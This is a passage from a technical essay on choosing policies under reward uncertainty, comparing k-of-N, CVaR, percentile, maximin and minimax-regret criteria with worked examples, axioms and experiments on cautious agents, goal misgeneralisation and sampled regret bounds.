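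With high probability, the error of a policy from a randomly chosen round shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The number of possible reward functions does not matter, because the algorithm only needs to sample from their distribution. Chen and Bowling proved this for problems with a fixed number of steps, and *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) extended it to discounted problems that never end.

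### Which weights make the problem easy

Chen and Bowling also prove, more generally, that an algorithm can efficiently find a nearly optimal policy if the weight never increases with the percentile and has only a limited number of jumps. Expected value, CVaR, the k-of-N objectives and BROIL's mixture all meet these conditions.

The percentile criterion puts all its weight on the 1 − η percentile and none on the percentiles below it, so the weight rises as one moves up from the bottom of the distribution.

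An opponent who could choose which reward functions receive the large weights would give them to those under which the policy does worst. If the weights never increase from the worst outcome to the best, the criterion already does this, so the score is the minimum over all ways of assigning the weights. Each assignment gives a score that is linear in f, and a minimum of linear functions has no misleading local peaks. The percentile criterion keeps the weight on the percentile, even though the opponent would move it to a worse outcome. Its score is therefore not such a minimum, and steady improvement can fail, as it did with policies A and B.

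The condition is sufficient, and Chen and Bowling conjecture that some form of it is also necessary. The condition separated all the criteria then known to be easy from those then known to be hard.

When transitions are uncertain, even the permitted weights are harder to handle, because the best policy may depend on everything the agent has seen and the computation required by Chen and Bowling's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of steps. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study criteria that depend only on the distribution of a policy's value. They find that, under mild further conditions, only the worst case, the best case and the expected value allow an agent to work out values one state at a time, as in ordinary planning. CVaR therefore needs other methods, and they list the difficulty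 of the general problem with uncertain transitions as unknown.

Chen and Bowling tested their algorithm on such a problem, a simplified model of diabetes treatment in which a patient injects insulin at three meals a day. The model has three actions and nine states, each combining a blood glucose level with a meal size. Both the rewards and the transition probabilities are uncertain, and a shared factor represents how much patients differ in their response to insulin. Chen and Bowling compared policies on more than 10,000 sampled models.

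The policy that was best for the average model did poorly. The 1-of-1 policy, which maximises expected value over the whole distribution, was better at almost every percentile. (If only the rewards were uncertain, the two policies would be the same, since value is linear in the reward.) The 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 policies also did better than the average-model policy at low percentiles. Both have a ratio of 20%, but the 10-of-50 policy did worse than the 1-of-5 policy in favourable models and slightly better in the worst 20%, as expected from its sharper drop in weight.

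### Learning to be cautious

So far, the reward distribution has come from a formula or from an inference method designed for the task. In 2021, Mohammedalamen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn this distribution from ordinary experience, and whether it would then act cautiously without being told which actions are safe.

The first task used by Mohammedalamen and colleagues has 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten actions correspond to the ten digits, and naming the right digit earns 1. An eleventh action, which is like asking for help, always earns 0.25. The agent knows the actions only by number, so it has to discover what the eleventh does. The researchers trained an ensemble of 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards, each with different starting values and a different order of examples. They treated each network as a sample from the reward distribution and ran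 100 rounds of k-of-N CFR with N up to 20. Such an ensemble may or may not reflect real uncertainty.

The agent then saw images of clothing and letters. The networks had all learned that the eleventh action, asking for help, earns 0.25, but their predictions differed on which digit a boot looks like. Suppose each network predicts a reward of either 0 or 1 for naming some digit, and the agent is choosing between naming that digit and asking for help. Under 1-of-20, naming the digit is better only if the probability that all 20 sampled networks predict 1 is above 0.25. This requires about 93% of the ensemble to predict 1, compared with 25% for an agent that maximises expected value.

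When the agent planned for one image at a time, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. Those rates were 46 and 69 times as high, respectively, as for agents that each relied on a single network. The letters it did not ask about, such as o, s and z, tended to look like digits. It asked for help on only 2% of new digit images, on which every policy was between 96% and 99% accurate.

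When the agent planned for all the images together, the figures fell to 29% for clothing and 6% for letters, because the opponent had to choose reward functions that were bad on average over thousands of images. A network that is wrong about boots may be right about shirts, so no network is the worst for every image. Both tests apply the k-of-N objective correctly, since value is an average over starting states, but they differ in whether the agent knows which image it faces when it plans.

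Later tasks made the cautious action less obvious. In one, help was sometimes unavailable, and asking for it then was the worst possible action. The cautious policies asked for help when it was available and otherwise chose actions with smaller potential losses. In a driving task, the agent had seen obstacles only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer of them. The others almost always drove at full speed.

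The method depends on the networks having learned which action is safe. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1% of the digits, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help more often. With so little data, the networks' predictions for the eleventh action did not agree on its steady reward of 0.25, so it looked as risky as the others. With 10% of the digits, lowering k increased requests for help even more than it did with the full set.

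### Work since 2023

In *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), Morrill, Walsh and colleagues use the k-of-N objective to choose a small set of tests for game-playing programs. Each sample pairs a program to be tested with an opinion about which tests matter most, and the loss is the error in the program's score. They tried the method on poker data and a car-racing simulator.

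*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) follows the 2021 work more directly. A robot waters plants in a room but sees its rewards in only one half. There it learns that watering ordinary plants is good and watering cacti is bad. The other half also contains plants of unfamiliar types. With a single reward model, the robot watered one of these types about four times per episode, roughly as often as the ordinary plants, perhaps because that type's numerical code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The 1-of-10 policy, with an ensemble of 500 reward models, watered that type 0.19 times as often, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often. The 5-of-10 policy did almost the same, with a ratio of 0.20, so the extra pessimism of the 1-of-10 policy changed little. The experiment shows that the robot became more careful,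 but not whether it was right to, because nobody specified whether the unfamiliar plants needed water.

Other recent methods penalise the spread of the reward distribution instead of averaging its tail. In a grid experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent knows the reward of every cell but one. When it uses the posterior mean, it goes through the unknown cell, which scores 8.0 against 5.2 for the way around. When it subtracts two standard deviations, the unknown cell's score drops to 2.7 and the agent goes around. If values are normally distributed, subtracting two standard deviations is close to averaging over the worst 5%.

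Similar rules are in use for language models, where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derives several of them from one formula,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain reward of a response. For a very large β this is the mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution it is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With other distributions, that last expression can fall below the score of even the most pessimistic model in an ensemble. CVaR cannot, because it is an average of scores that the models actually give. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for distributions with heavy tails, where one very low reward can dominate the exponential. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

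These rules treat each response separately, as in the test with one image at a time, so the worst case can come from different reward models for different responses. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), a variance penalty cut the measured risk for the small model GPT-2 from 0.29 to 0.05. In a further test, the penalty helped less as the uncertainty became more similar across responses, because applying the same penalty to every response doesn't change which one is best.

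*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model to follow many CVaR levels, so a user can change the level without retraining. Its proposed human evaluation averages the scores of the worst responses to each prompt. Those worst cases come from randomness in the model's answers, whereas the worst cases in BROIL come from uncertainty about the reward function. The paper leaves open how to choose the level, a difficulty it notes is inherent to CVaR. Studies of energy systems often use tails between 1% and 10%, all of which lead to M in the running example. Psychologists have estimated the level that best fits a person's past choices.

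## Should the guarantee concern value or loss?

Minimax regret is maximin with value measured relative to V*(r), the best value that any policy can reach under the reward function r. Minimising the largest regret, V*(r) − r · f, is the same as maximising the smallest value of r · f − V*(r).

A policy's value can also be measured relative to that of a baseline policy, such as the demonstrator in Brown and colleagues' work. If the agent can follow the baseline itself, this criterion tends to favour doing so, because the baseline guarantees a difference of zero and another policy can guarantee more only by beating it under every reward function. In the running example, the agent picks whichever of M, R and P is the baseline. Measuring from V*(r) favours no single policy in this way, since different policies usually achieve V*(r) under different reward functions.

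### What each guarantee implies about the other

The conversions that gave a lowest value of −20 for R and a maximum regret of 90 for M work for any reward set. A policy with a maximum regret of δ has a value of at least min V* − δ under every reward function in the set, where min V* is the lowest value of V*(r) over the set. A policy with a value of at least v under every reward function has a regret of at most max V* − v.

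Together, these bounds limit how far the two criteria can disagree. Let D be the difference between max V* and min V*, v the highest value that any policy can guarantee, and δ the minimax regret. The maximin policy has a maximum regret of at most max V* − v, so δ cannot be larger than that. The minimax regret policy then has a value of at least

min V* − δ ≥ min V* − max V* + v = v − D

By the same reasoning, the maximin policy has a maximum regret of at most δ + D. In the running example, D is 90. When D is zero, the best value is the same under every reward function, so the two criteria agree, as Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics For Decision Making*.

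When D is large, each criterion can do very badly by the other's standard. Maximin ignores how much there is to gain, so if P were worth a million under r1, a maximin agent would still pick M and could lose 999,990. Minimax regret can accept an arbitrarily bad outcome if the possible gain is large enough, however improbable that gain is. Once P is worth more than 1,090 under r1, R can lose more than 1,010, which is the most that P can lose. A minimax-regret agent then picks P, even though P is still worth −1000 under r2. An agent that can randomise starts to mix in P at a lower value of P under r1.

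Manski's data on juvenile sentencing in Utah provide a real case where the criteria disagree. Judges confined 11% of the male offenders, and 23% of those committed no new offence within two years. Of the other 89%, 41% committed none. Nobody knows how either group would have done under the other sentence. The share with no new offence could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 92% if judges confined everyone, and from 36% to 47% if they confined nobody.

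Under maximin, the planner compares the lower ends of these ranges and confines nobody. Under minimax regret, the planner confines everyone, because that could turn out at most 45 percentage points worse than confining nobody, while confining nobody could turn out 55 points worse than confining everyone. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the general rule for two options with separate ranges. It amounts to choosing the option with the higher midpoint, here 47% for confining everyone against 42% for confining nobody. If the planner can split the population, minimax regret leads to confining 55% of offenders, which lowers the maximum regret to 25 points.

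An option that could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time has a midpoint of 50%, so by the midpoint rule minimax regret ranks it above any option known to succeed less than half of the time. Maximin never ranks it above an option whose success rate is certain to be above 0%. In the Utah data, confinement has a high midpoint because so little is known about it.

### Four changes to the running example

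Small changes to the table of values show what else each criterion responds to. The choices below are among pure policies.

| Change | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|
| None | M | R |
| A fourth reward function gives every policy −1000 | All three tie | R |
| Every value under r2 rises by 100 | R | R |
| Every value under r1 is multiplied by 0.1 | M | M |
| A fourth policy is worth −500, 200 and −500 | M | M |

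The first two changes are arguments against maximin, and the last two are arguments against minimax regret.

### A reward function under which nothing helps

Suppose the owner might dislike having a robot in the house at all, in which case every policy is worth −1000. Maximin then ranks all three policies equally. All three have zero regret under this reward function, so including it doesn't change the minimax regret choice.

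Comparing the second-lowest values would break the tie and lead back to M, but this result is fragile. If M were worth −1001 under the new reward function, maximin with this tie-break would pick R because of a difference of 1 in a situation where every policy is terrible. M's regret under that reward function would be only 1.

Savage made a similar objection in 1951, calling maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complaining that it can lead people to ignore relevant experiments. In Manski's example, a doctor has to decide how to use the results of a trial of two treatments, whose success rates could initially be anything. In the worst case, neither treatment ever works and every way of using the results has a value of zero, so maximin gives the doctor no reason to use them. In common trial designs, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial.

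Choosing by minimax regret can also mean ignoring data. According to Manski, the economist Jörg Stoye found that this happens when patients differ in a continuous trait and the doctor assumes nothing about how the treatment's effect depends on it.

A designer might want to give doubtful reward functions less influence without removing them. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each possibility a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how fully it belongs in the set. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to one. Weighted minimax regret multiplies each regret by the weight of its reward function. In the running example, if r1 and r3 have a weight of 1, the agent picks P when the weight of r2 is below about 0.02 and R otherwise.

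Dominitz and Manski find that the same step works badly for maximin. If r2 has a weight of zero, every policy's weighted value under r2 is zero. That is the lowest weighted value for P, M and R, so they tie, although P would win if r2 were left out. Raising the weight of a reward function can also make maximin reject the policy that is best under that function. Suppose A is worth 20 and 3 under two reward functions, and B is worth 10 and 5. If the weights are 0.1 and 1, A's lowest weighted value is 2 and B's is 1, so maximin picks A. If the first weight rises to 0.5, A's lowest weighted value is 3 and B's is 5, so maximin picks B.

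This second failure cannot occur with negative values, because a larger weight makes a negative value lower, yet Dominitz and Manski use negative values to illustrate it. Subtracting a constant that makes every value negative therefore avoids both failures, but the weighted choice then depends on the constant chosen. Regret does not need such a constant, because zero regret already has a meaning.

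### Shifting the values under one reward function

The second change adds 100 to every value under r2. M is then worth 10, 110 and 10, and R is worth 80, 80 and 15. R's lowest value is now 15 and M's is 10, so maximin switches from M to R. CVaR over the worst 10% also switches, because it too depends on the level of each value. The shift leaves every regret unchanged, as in the earlier example with paths A and B.

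Such a shift can easily happen by accident. In a process that never ends, a policy's occupancy frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9, adding 10 to every r(s, a) adds 100 to the value of every policy. Demonstrations and comparisons of policies cannot reveal this addition, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a baseline for their sampled rewards.

The case for maximin is stronger when zero has a real meaning. Suppose values are amounts of money and a firm fails if it loses more than 15. R is worth −20 under r2, so the firm could fail even with a maximum regret of 30. If every option were worth 100 more under r2, the firm would survive choosing R, so it makes sense for maximin's choice to change. A defender of regret can answer that the reward function should already include the cost of failure. If it does, a regret of 30 is equally bad wherever it occurs, and the extra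 100 is irrelevant because the agent receives it whatever it does.

### Changing the scale of one reward function

The third change divides every value under r1 by ten, so P is worth 10, M is worth 1 and R is worth 8. M's regret under r1 falls from 90 to 9, and its maximum regret is now 10, under r3. R still has a regret of 30 under r2, so M replaces R as the minimax-regret choice. An agent that can randomise still uses both policies, but it chooses R with probability 0.29 instead of 0.9.

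Demonstrations by an expert who always acts optimally reveal neither the scale of a reward function nor its zero point. The unknown scale is a serious objection to minimax regret for inferred rewards, but it also applies to maximin. In the earlier example with two paths, A was worth 12 and 4 under two sampled rewards, and B was worth 2 and 6. Maximin picks A. If the first sampled reward is multiplied by ten, A is worth 120 and 4 and B is worth 20 and 6, and maximin picks B.

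Minimax regret therefore requires a common unit, to compare a loss of 20 under r1 with a loss of 30 under r2, while maximin requires a common level, to compare a value of 10 under r1 with −20 under r2. For a choice among pure policies, maximin requires only the order of the values. Suppose we shrink the part of every value above 10 to a tenth of its size, so that 100 becomes 19 and 80 becomes 17. M remains the maximin choice because the order of the values is unchanged. But M's maximum regret falls to 9, so M replaces R as the minimax regret choice.

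One response is to rescale each reward function so that the best policy is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. In the running example, R's regrets become 0.22, 0.03 and 0.5, and P and M each have a maximum regret of 1, so minimax regret picks R. Multiplying r1 by 0.1 no longer affects the result. But rescaling also removes information about the stakes. A loss of 5 under r3, where the policies differ by at most 10, now counts far more than a loss of 30 under r2, even if the designer knows that r2 involves a disaster and r3 a slightly dusty floor.

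### Adding a policy that the agent does not choose

In the fourth change, the robot can also cover the strange patch with sealant. This policy, N, is worth 200 under r2, where the patch is dangerous, and −500 under r1 and r3, where the sealant only ruins the floor. N has a maximum regret of 600, so the agent does not choose it. But adding N raises the best value under r2 from 10 to 200, which increases every other policy's regret there by 190. R's maximum regret becomes 220 and M's becomes 190, so the agent switches from R to M.

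The values of R and M have not changed. The comparison between them changes because both now have their largest loss under r2, where M is better, so R's advantage of 70 under r1 no longer matters. An agent that can randomise chooses N with probability 1/7 and M otherwise, so it still drops R.

The mathematician Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied criteria for decisions without probabilities by asking which axioms they satisfy. He published the work in a book in 1954. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explain several axioms of this kind in plain words. Three are relevant here:

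- **Bonus invariance:** adding a constant to every policy's value under one reward function does not change the choice.
- **Row adjunction:** adding a policy does not change how the criterion ranks the others.
- **Column duplication:** listing the same reward function twice does not change the choice.

Maximin violates bonus invariance, as the second change shows, and minimax regret violates row adjunction, as the fourth shows. Summing each policy's values over the list satisfies both conditions but violates column duplication.

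No reasonable criterion can satisfy all three if it also treats the reward functions alike. Suppose A is worth 3 under one reward function and 0 under another, and B is worth 0 and 2. Adding 0.5 to both policies' values under the second reward function makes A worth 3 and 0.5, and B worth 0 and 2.5. Swapping B's values would make it worth 2.5 and 0, which is worse than A under both reward functions. A criterion that treats the reward functions alike must rank B the same after the swap, so it must prefer A. By similar arguments, it must always prefer the policy with the higher total. But if the second reward function appears on the list twice, the totals are 3 for A and 4 for B, so the criterion must switch to B.

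Maximising expected value avoids this conflict, because two copies of a reward function would split its probability between them. Without probabilities, one has to decide which axiom to give up.

These results also depend on which values are possible under each reward function. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that maximin is still the only criterion that satisfies Milnor's axioms when different states allow different outcomes, as long as those outcomes overlap. If some states always give lower values than all the others, a criterion that ignores those states also satisfies the axioms. A supporter of maximin could therefore ignore a reward function under which every policy is worth, say, −2000, without violating the axioms.

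### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that the presence of an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes violations of it as very widespread among regret-based rules. A rule that violates it can change how it ranks two options depending on which others are available. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of four actions. If one of those three becomes unavailable, the player strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other.

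Manski replies that Chernoff gave no argument for the requirement beyond his own sense of what is reasonable. Manski thinks a violation matters only if it makes the decision-maker worse off. If only one option minimises the maximum regret, a violation never leads to a dominated choice, meaning one that some other option equals or beats in every case and beats in at least one. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that one cannot judge such axioms without considering the context of the decision.

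This reply shows that minimax regret avoids the obvious mistake of choosing a dominated action, but many bad choices are undominated. In the running example, P, M and R are all undominated. The violation also matters in practice because whoever decides which actions a robot has can influence its choice by adding actions it will never take.

In 2011, Stoye responded by replacing the axiom with a weaker one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) restates it as independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, under which a new option may affect the choice among the old ones only if it is strictly better than all of them in at least one case. N may affect the choice because it is the best policy under r2. If N were worth 5 under r2, adding it would change neither V* nor the agent's choice. Together with Stoye's other axioms, the weaker axiom implies minimax regret.

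*Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the weaker axiom rules out some kinds of manipulation, including the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one look attractive. However, the paper also derives a rule that mirrors minimax regret by staying as far as possible from the worst available option instead of as close as possible to the best. This rule satisfies a matching axiom about options that are never strictly the worst. The paper considers the two rules about equally reasonable, so the axioms alone do not explain why the best option should be the reference point.

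The best argument for that reference point is that V*(r) is what the agent could have achieved if it had known r. As Manski puts it, maximum regret measures how much the lack of knowledge reduces the quality of a decision. On this view, N is relevant even if the agent never chooses it, because the agent loses more by not knowing about the patch when N is available. That is a good reason to ask the owner about the patch, but a weaker reason to prefer M to R when there is nobody to ask.

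### Training against an adversary

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares what agents learn when they are trained for expected value, minimax regret or maximin. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. In the paper's simplest task, a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find cheese. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

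The reward function is fixed here and the maze varies, so the set of mazes takes the place of the reward set. Suppose the total reward is always between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training mazes are telling ones. A mouse that behaves perfectly in the other mazes and gets nothing in the telling ones has an average value at most α below the best. Training that only ensures a policy within ε of the best may produce this mouse if α is no larger than ε. If telling mazes later make up a share β of all mazes, and the mouse loses more than C in each by pursuing the wrong goal, its average loss is more than βC.

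With minimax regret, an adversary picks the mazes where the policy has the highest regret. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be the best in every maze, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each maze, so its average regret over any mix of mazes is also at most ε. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best for every mix is within ε of the minimax regret.

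In the experiments, ordinary training drew mazes at random from a fixed distribution. Two regret-based methods kept a store of mazes with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. The more advanced method also edited stored mazes to make similar ones, but in the main experiments its edits did not turn ordinary mazes into telling ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of telling mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents almost entirely on telling mazes.

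In the cheese task, every regret-based method led to the intended behaviour when 1% of the training mazes distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. Ordinary training needed about 10%. In a second task, where the cheese was usually on a dish and the mouse could learn to look for dishes instead, ordinary training needed only about 1%.

The third task showed that a regret-based method can fail when it estimates regret poorly. The mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. Telling mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes its time. The more advanced regret-based method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from experience. It took the highest reward the mouse had received in a maze as the best possible result there. With so few chests,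 the mouse seldom got a high reward by chance, so the telling mazes appeared to have little regret and the adversary neglected them. When a graph algorithm calculated the best possible result exactly, the same method was robust in all three tasks, whatever the share of telling mazes.

Unlike a guarantee about value, a guarantee about loss therefore requires knowing V*(r). If the estimate of V*(r) is too low, the true regret can exceed the calculated bound by the size of the error. The linear programs described earlier avoid this problem because they find V*(r) by planning, which is not possible in every task.

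Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a maximin adversary, which looked for mazes where the mouse received the least reward. For most of the training distributions in the cheese task, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with at most about 18% of randomly generated mazes. Every policy gets zero in an unsolvable maze, so the mouse could learn nothing from these mazes, and it did badly even in ordinary ones. Unsolvable mazes have the same effect as the reward function under which every policy is worth −1000.

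Removing the unsolvable mazes would only partly solve the problem. Because of discounting, even the best policy gets less reward when the cheese is far away. Once the mouse is guaranteed as much as it can get in the hardest maze, maximin gives it no reason to do better in easier ones.

### When the agent cannot see which reward function is true

The guarantee for the cheese task depends on the mouse seeing which maze it is in. An agent that does not know its reward function is like a mouse that cannot see the maze. It has to use one policy for every possible reward function, so it usually cannot achieve zero regret. In the running example, the lowest maximum regret that any mixture of policies can achieve is 27.

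For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Some regret is irreducible, because no single policy is best under every reward function. With the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the average of the best values is 91.5, but the highest expected value of any single policy is R's 71.75. The irreducible regret is the difference, 19.75. A policy with a maximum regret of 27 also has an expected regret of at most 27, so its expected value is at most 27 − 19.75 = 7.25 below R's. The minimax regret mixture of R and M has an expected value of 65.6, which is 6.2 below R's. If r1 were certain to be true, the irreducible regret would be zero, and the mixture would be 27 below the best policy, the most the guarantee allows.

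The remaining slack leads to a problem that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman et al., 2024) calls regret stagnation. Suppose the robot can also empty its dustbin without penalty, which is worth 20 under r3 and nothing under r1 or r2. The best value under r3 rises to 40. A robot that follows the mixture but never empties the bin has a regret of 25.5 under r3. Its maximum regret is still 27, so it satisfies the minimax regret criterion, although emptying the bin would be better under r3 and no worse under r1 or r2. Manski's assurance that the choice is undominated does not apply here, because two policies now minimise the maximum regret.

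In training, the adversary keeps choosing situations like r1 and r2, where the regret is highest but cannot be reduced further. The agent gets no practice in situations like r3, where it could still improve.

Beukman and colleagues refine the criterion by applying it repeatedly. The agent first minimises the largest regret, then keeps its behaviour in the worst cases fixed and minimises the largest regret among the rest, and so on. In the example, the robot would then empty the bin. Maximin needs a similar refinement, because M has its lowest value, 10, under r1 and r2, so emptying the bin would not raise M's guarantee either.

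## What a percentile leaves unbounded, and what sampling can certify

Unlike maximin and minimax regret, the percentile criterion sets no limit that holds under every reward function in the set, which is why Regan and Boutilier object that it offers no bound.

The running example supports them. At η = 0.9 the agent would still pick P if P were worth minus a million under r2, because the calculation does not use the value under r2.

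They are also right that the criterion isn't "fully Bayesian". A Bayesian agent maximises expected utility, but no single utility function describes the percentile criterion, because it fixes the probability of reaching a target and lets the target vary from policy to policy. Maximising the probability of reaching a fixed target y does maximise expected utility, with a utility of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it.

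The claim that it offers no bound goes too far. Apart from the bound that holds with probability η, the criterion covers every individual reward function whose probability is above 1 − η. If the value under such a function were below y, the policy would reach y with a probability below η. The criterion also limits the expected value, provided that no value can fall below some number L:

expected value ≥ ηy + (1 − η)L

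Designers often know such an L. If every r(s, a) is at least −100 and γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth less than −1000. For P at η = 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1000) = −10. P's actual expected value is 41, because P is worth 20 under r3. With normally distributed rewards there is no L, and the percentile alone does not bound the expected value.

### Adding the average of the tail

CVaR, the average over the worst 1 − η share, can replace L in this formula. For P, this gives 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−490) = 41, which is exact here.

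An average can still hide a very bad reward function if that function is improbable enough. Suppose a policy's CVaR is c and none of its values exceeds U. Under a reward function with probability p, where p is at most 1 − η, its value is then at least

U − (1 − η)(U − c) / p

With η = 0.9, U = 100 and c = 10, this limit is −80 for a reward function with probability 0.05 and −8,900 for one with probability 0.001.

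In the running example, suppose the probability of r2 falls to 0.0004 and the probability of r3 rises to compensate. At η = 0.9 the CVaR is then 15.9 for P, 14.9 for R and 10 for M, so the agent picks P and accepts a one in 2,500 chance of a value of −1000. This may seem reasonable to someone who trusts the probabilities, since the −1000 outcome now contributes only −0.4 to P's expected value. A limit that holds under every reward function requires maximin or minimax regret.

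### Percentiles of regret

One can also take a percentile of a policy's regret, which is the smallest δ such that the regret is at most δ with probability at least η. Brown and Niekum (2017) use it in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to judge policies that a robot has learned from demonstrations. The table compares this percentile with the percentile of value.

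| Policy | Value reached, η = 0.9 | Regret not exceeded, η = 0.9 | Value reached, η = 0.96 | Regret not exceeded, η = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | −1000 | 1010 |
| M | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| R | 80 | 20 | −20 | 30 |

At η = 0.9 the percentile of value and the percentile of regret both favour P. The percentile of regret still does not take the tail into account, since P's regret of 1010 under r2 could be any size without changing the result. The two measures differ once η is above 0.95 and the guarantee has to cover r2. The percentile of value then favours M, as maximin does, and the percentile of regret favours R, as minimax regret does. The percentile of regret therefore lies between the percentile criterion and minimax regret, at a position set by η.

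Like minimax regret, it needs a common unit, which demonstrations do not supply. Brown and Niekum assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. This makes the losses comparable by convention but does not measure how much is at stake.

### Estimating the percentile from samples

Brown and Niekum's algorithm takes a policy and a set of demonstrations, and has four steps:

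1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior, which favours those under which the demonstrated actions have a higher long-run value than the alternatives.
2. For each reward function, find the best policy and calculate the regret of the policy under evaluation.
3. Sort the N losses.
4. Report a loss slightly further up the list than the η-percentile of the sample, to allow for sampling error.

The policy can come from any source, including a programmer. The demonstrations can be incomplete or imperfect, because the algorithm compares the policy with the optimal policy for each sampled reward, not with the demonstrator's behaviour. The main drawback is that the sampler has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it evaluates.

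For comparison, Brown and Niekum derived a worst-case bound that does not use the posterior. If the demonstrator acts optimally, the policy's regret is the weighted sum of the differences between the demonstrator's feature totals and the policy's. Regret is greatest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest difference, so it cannot exceed that difference.

They tested both bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain, whose rewards the robot had to infer. The worst-case bound was never too low. The percentile bounds were seldom too low and were much tighter. Another test used a policy from an older learning algorithm for which Syed and Schapire had proved a theoretical guarantee. The bound on the 95th percentile averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it covered the true loss 98% of the time. The theoretical guarantee was 142.6 after one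 demonstration and 47.5 after nine. Both values are uninformative, because the rewards of two terrains differ by at most 1 and the discount weights sum to 10, so no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. Lowering the theoretical guarantee to 0.94 would have taken 23,146 demonstrations.

The true rewards in this experiment came from the same uniform distribution that the algorithm used as its prior. The results therefore support the calculation but do not show how well it works with a wrong prior.

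In a second experiment, the robot saw one demonstration of safe driving on a three-lane highway. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but avoided other cars and stayed on the road. Brown and Niekum then calculated both bounds for three policies.

| Policy | Average collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | Bound on the 95th percentile of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
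| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy spends most of its time in the right lane, unlike the demonstrator, and the worst-case weights count only this difference. Collisions are rarer than lane positions, so they produce smaller differences in the feature totals. The posterior gives little weight to a reward function based only on lanes, because the demonstrator kept steering around cars, so the percentile bound ranks the three policies correctly. A supporter of worst-case criteria could reply that the reward set should have excluded such a function, but that requires judging which functions the evidence rules out, and the posterior already does this here.

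### How many samples are enough

A sample can miss bad reward functions by chance, so the percentile of the sampled losses may be lower than the true one. Each sampled loss lies above the true η-percentile with probability at most 1 − η. In the worst case, where the probability is exactly 1 − η, the kth largest of N losses is too low only if fewer than k samples land in that tail. The chance of this is

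Σ C(N, i) (1 − η)ⁱ η^(N − i), with i running from 0 to k − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. One minus this chance is the confidence. The confidence concerns the luck of the draw, while η concerns which reward function is true. The formula holds for any distribution.

Suppose N is 1000 and we want 95% confidence in a bound on the 95th percentile. Brown and Niekum's rule, which approximates the formula with a normal distribution, selects the 961st smallest loss. The exact confidence for that loss is 94.0%, which falls short of 95% because their sum includes one term too many. The 962nd smallest loss gives 95.7%.

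The slip hardly matters with 1000 samples, but with 50 the rule selects the largest loss. The chance that all 50 samples fall outside the worst 5% of the distribution is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so the confidence is only 92.3%, and there is no larger loss to use instead. Reaching 95% confidence takes at least 59 samples for the 95th percentile and 299 for the 99th.

These figures assume independent samples. Brown and Niekum's sampler moves through the space of reward functions in small steps, so consecutive samples are similar. In the grid experiments, they ran it for 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th sample, which left about 500. If 59 samples carried as much information as 30 independent ones, the confidence would be 79%.

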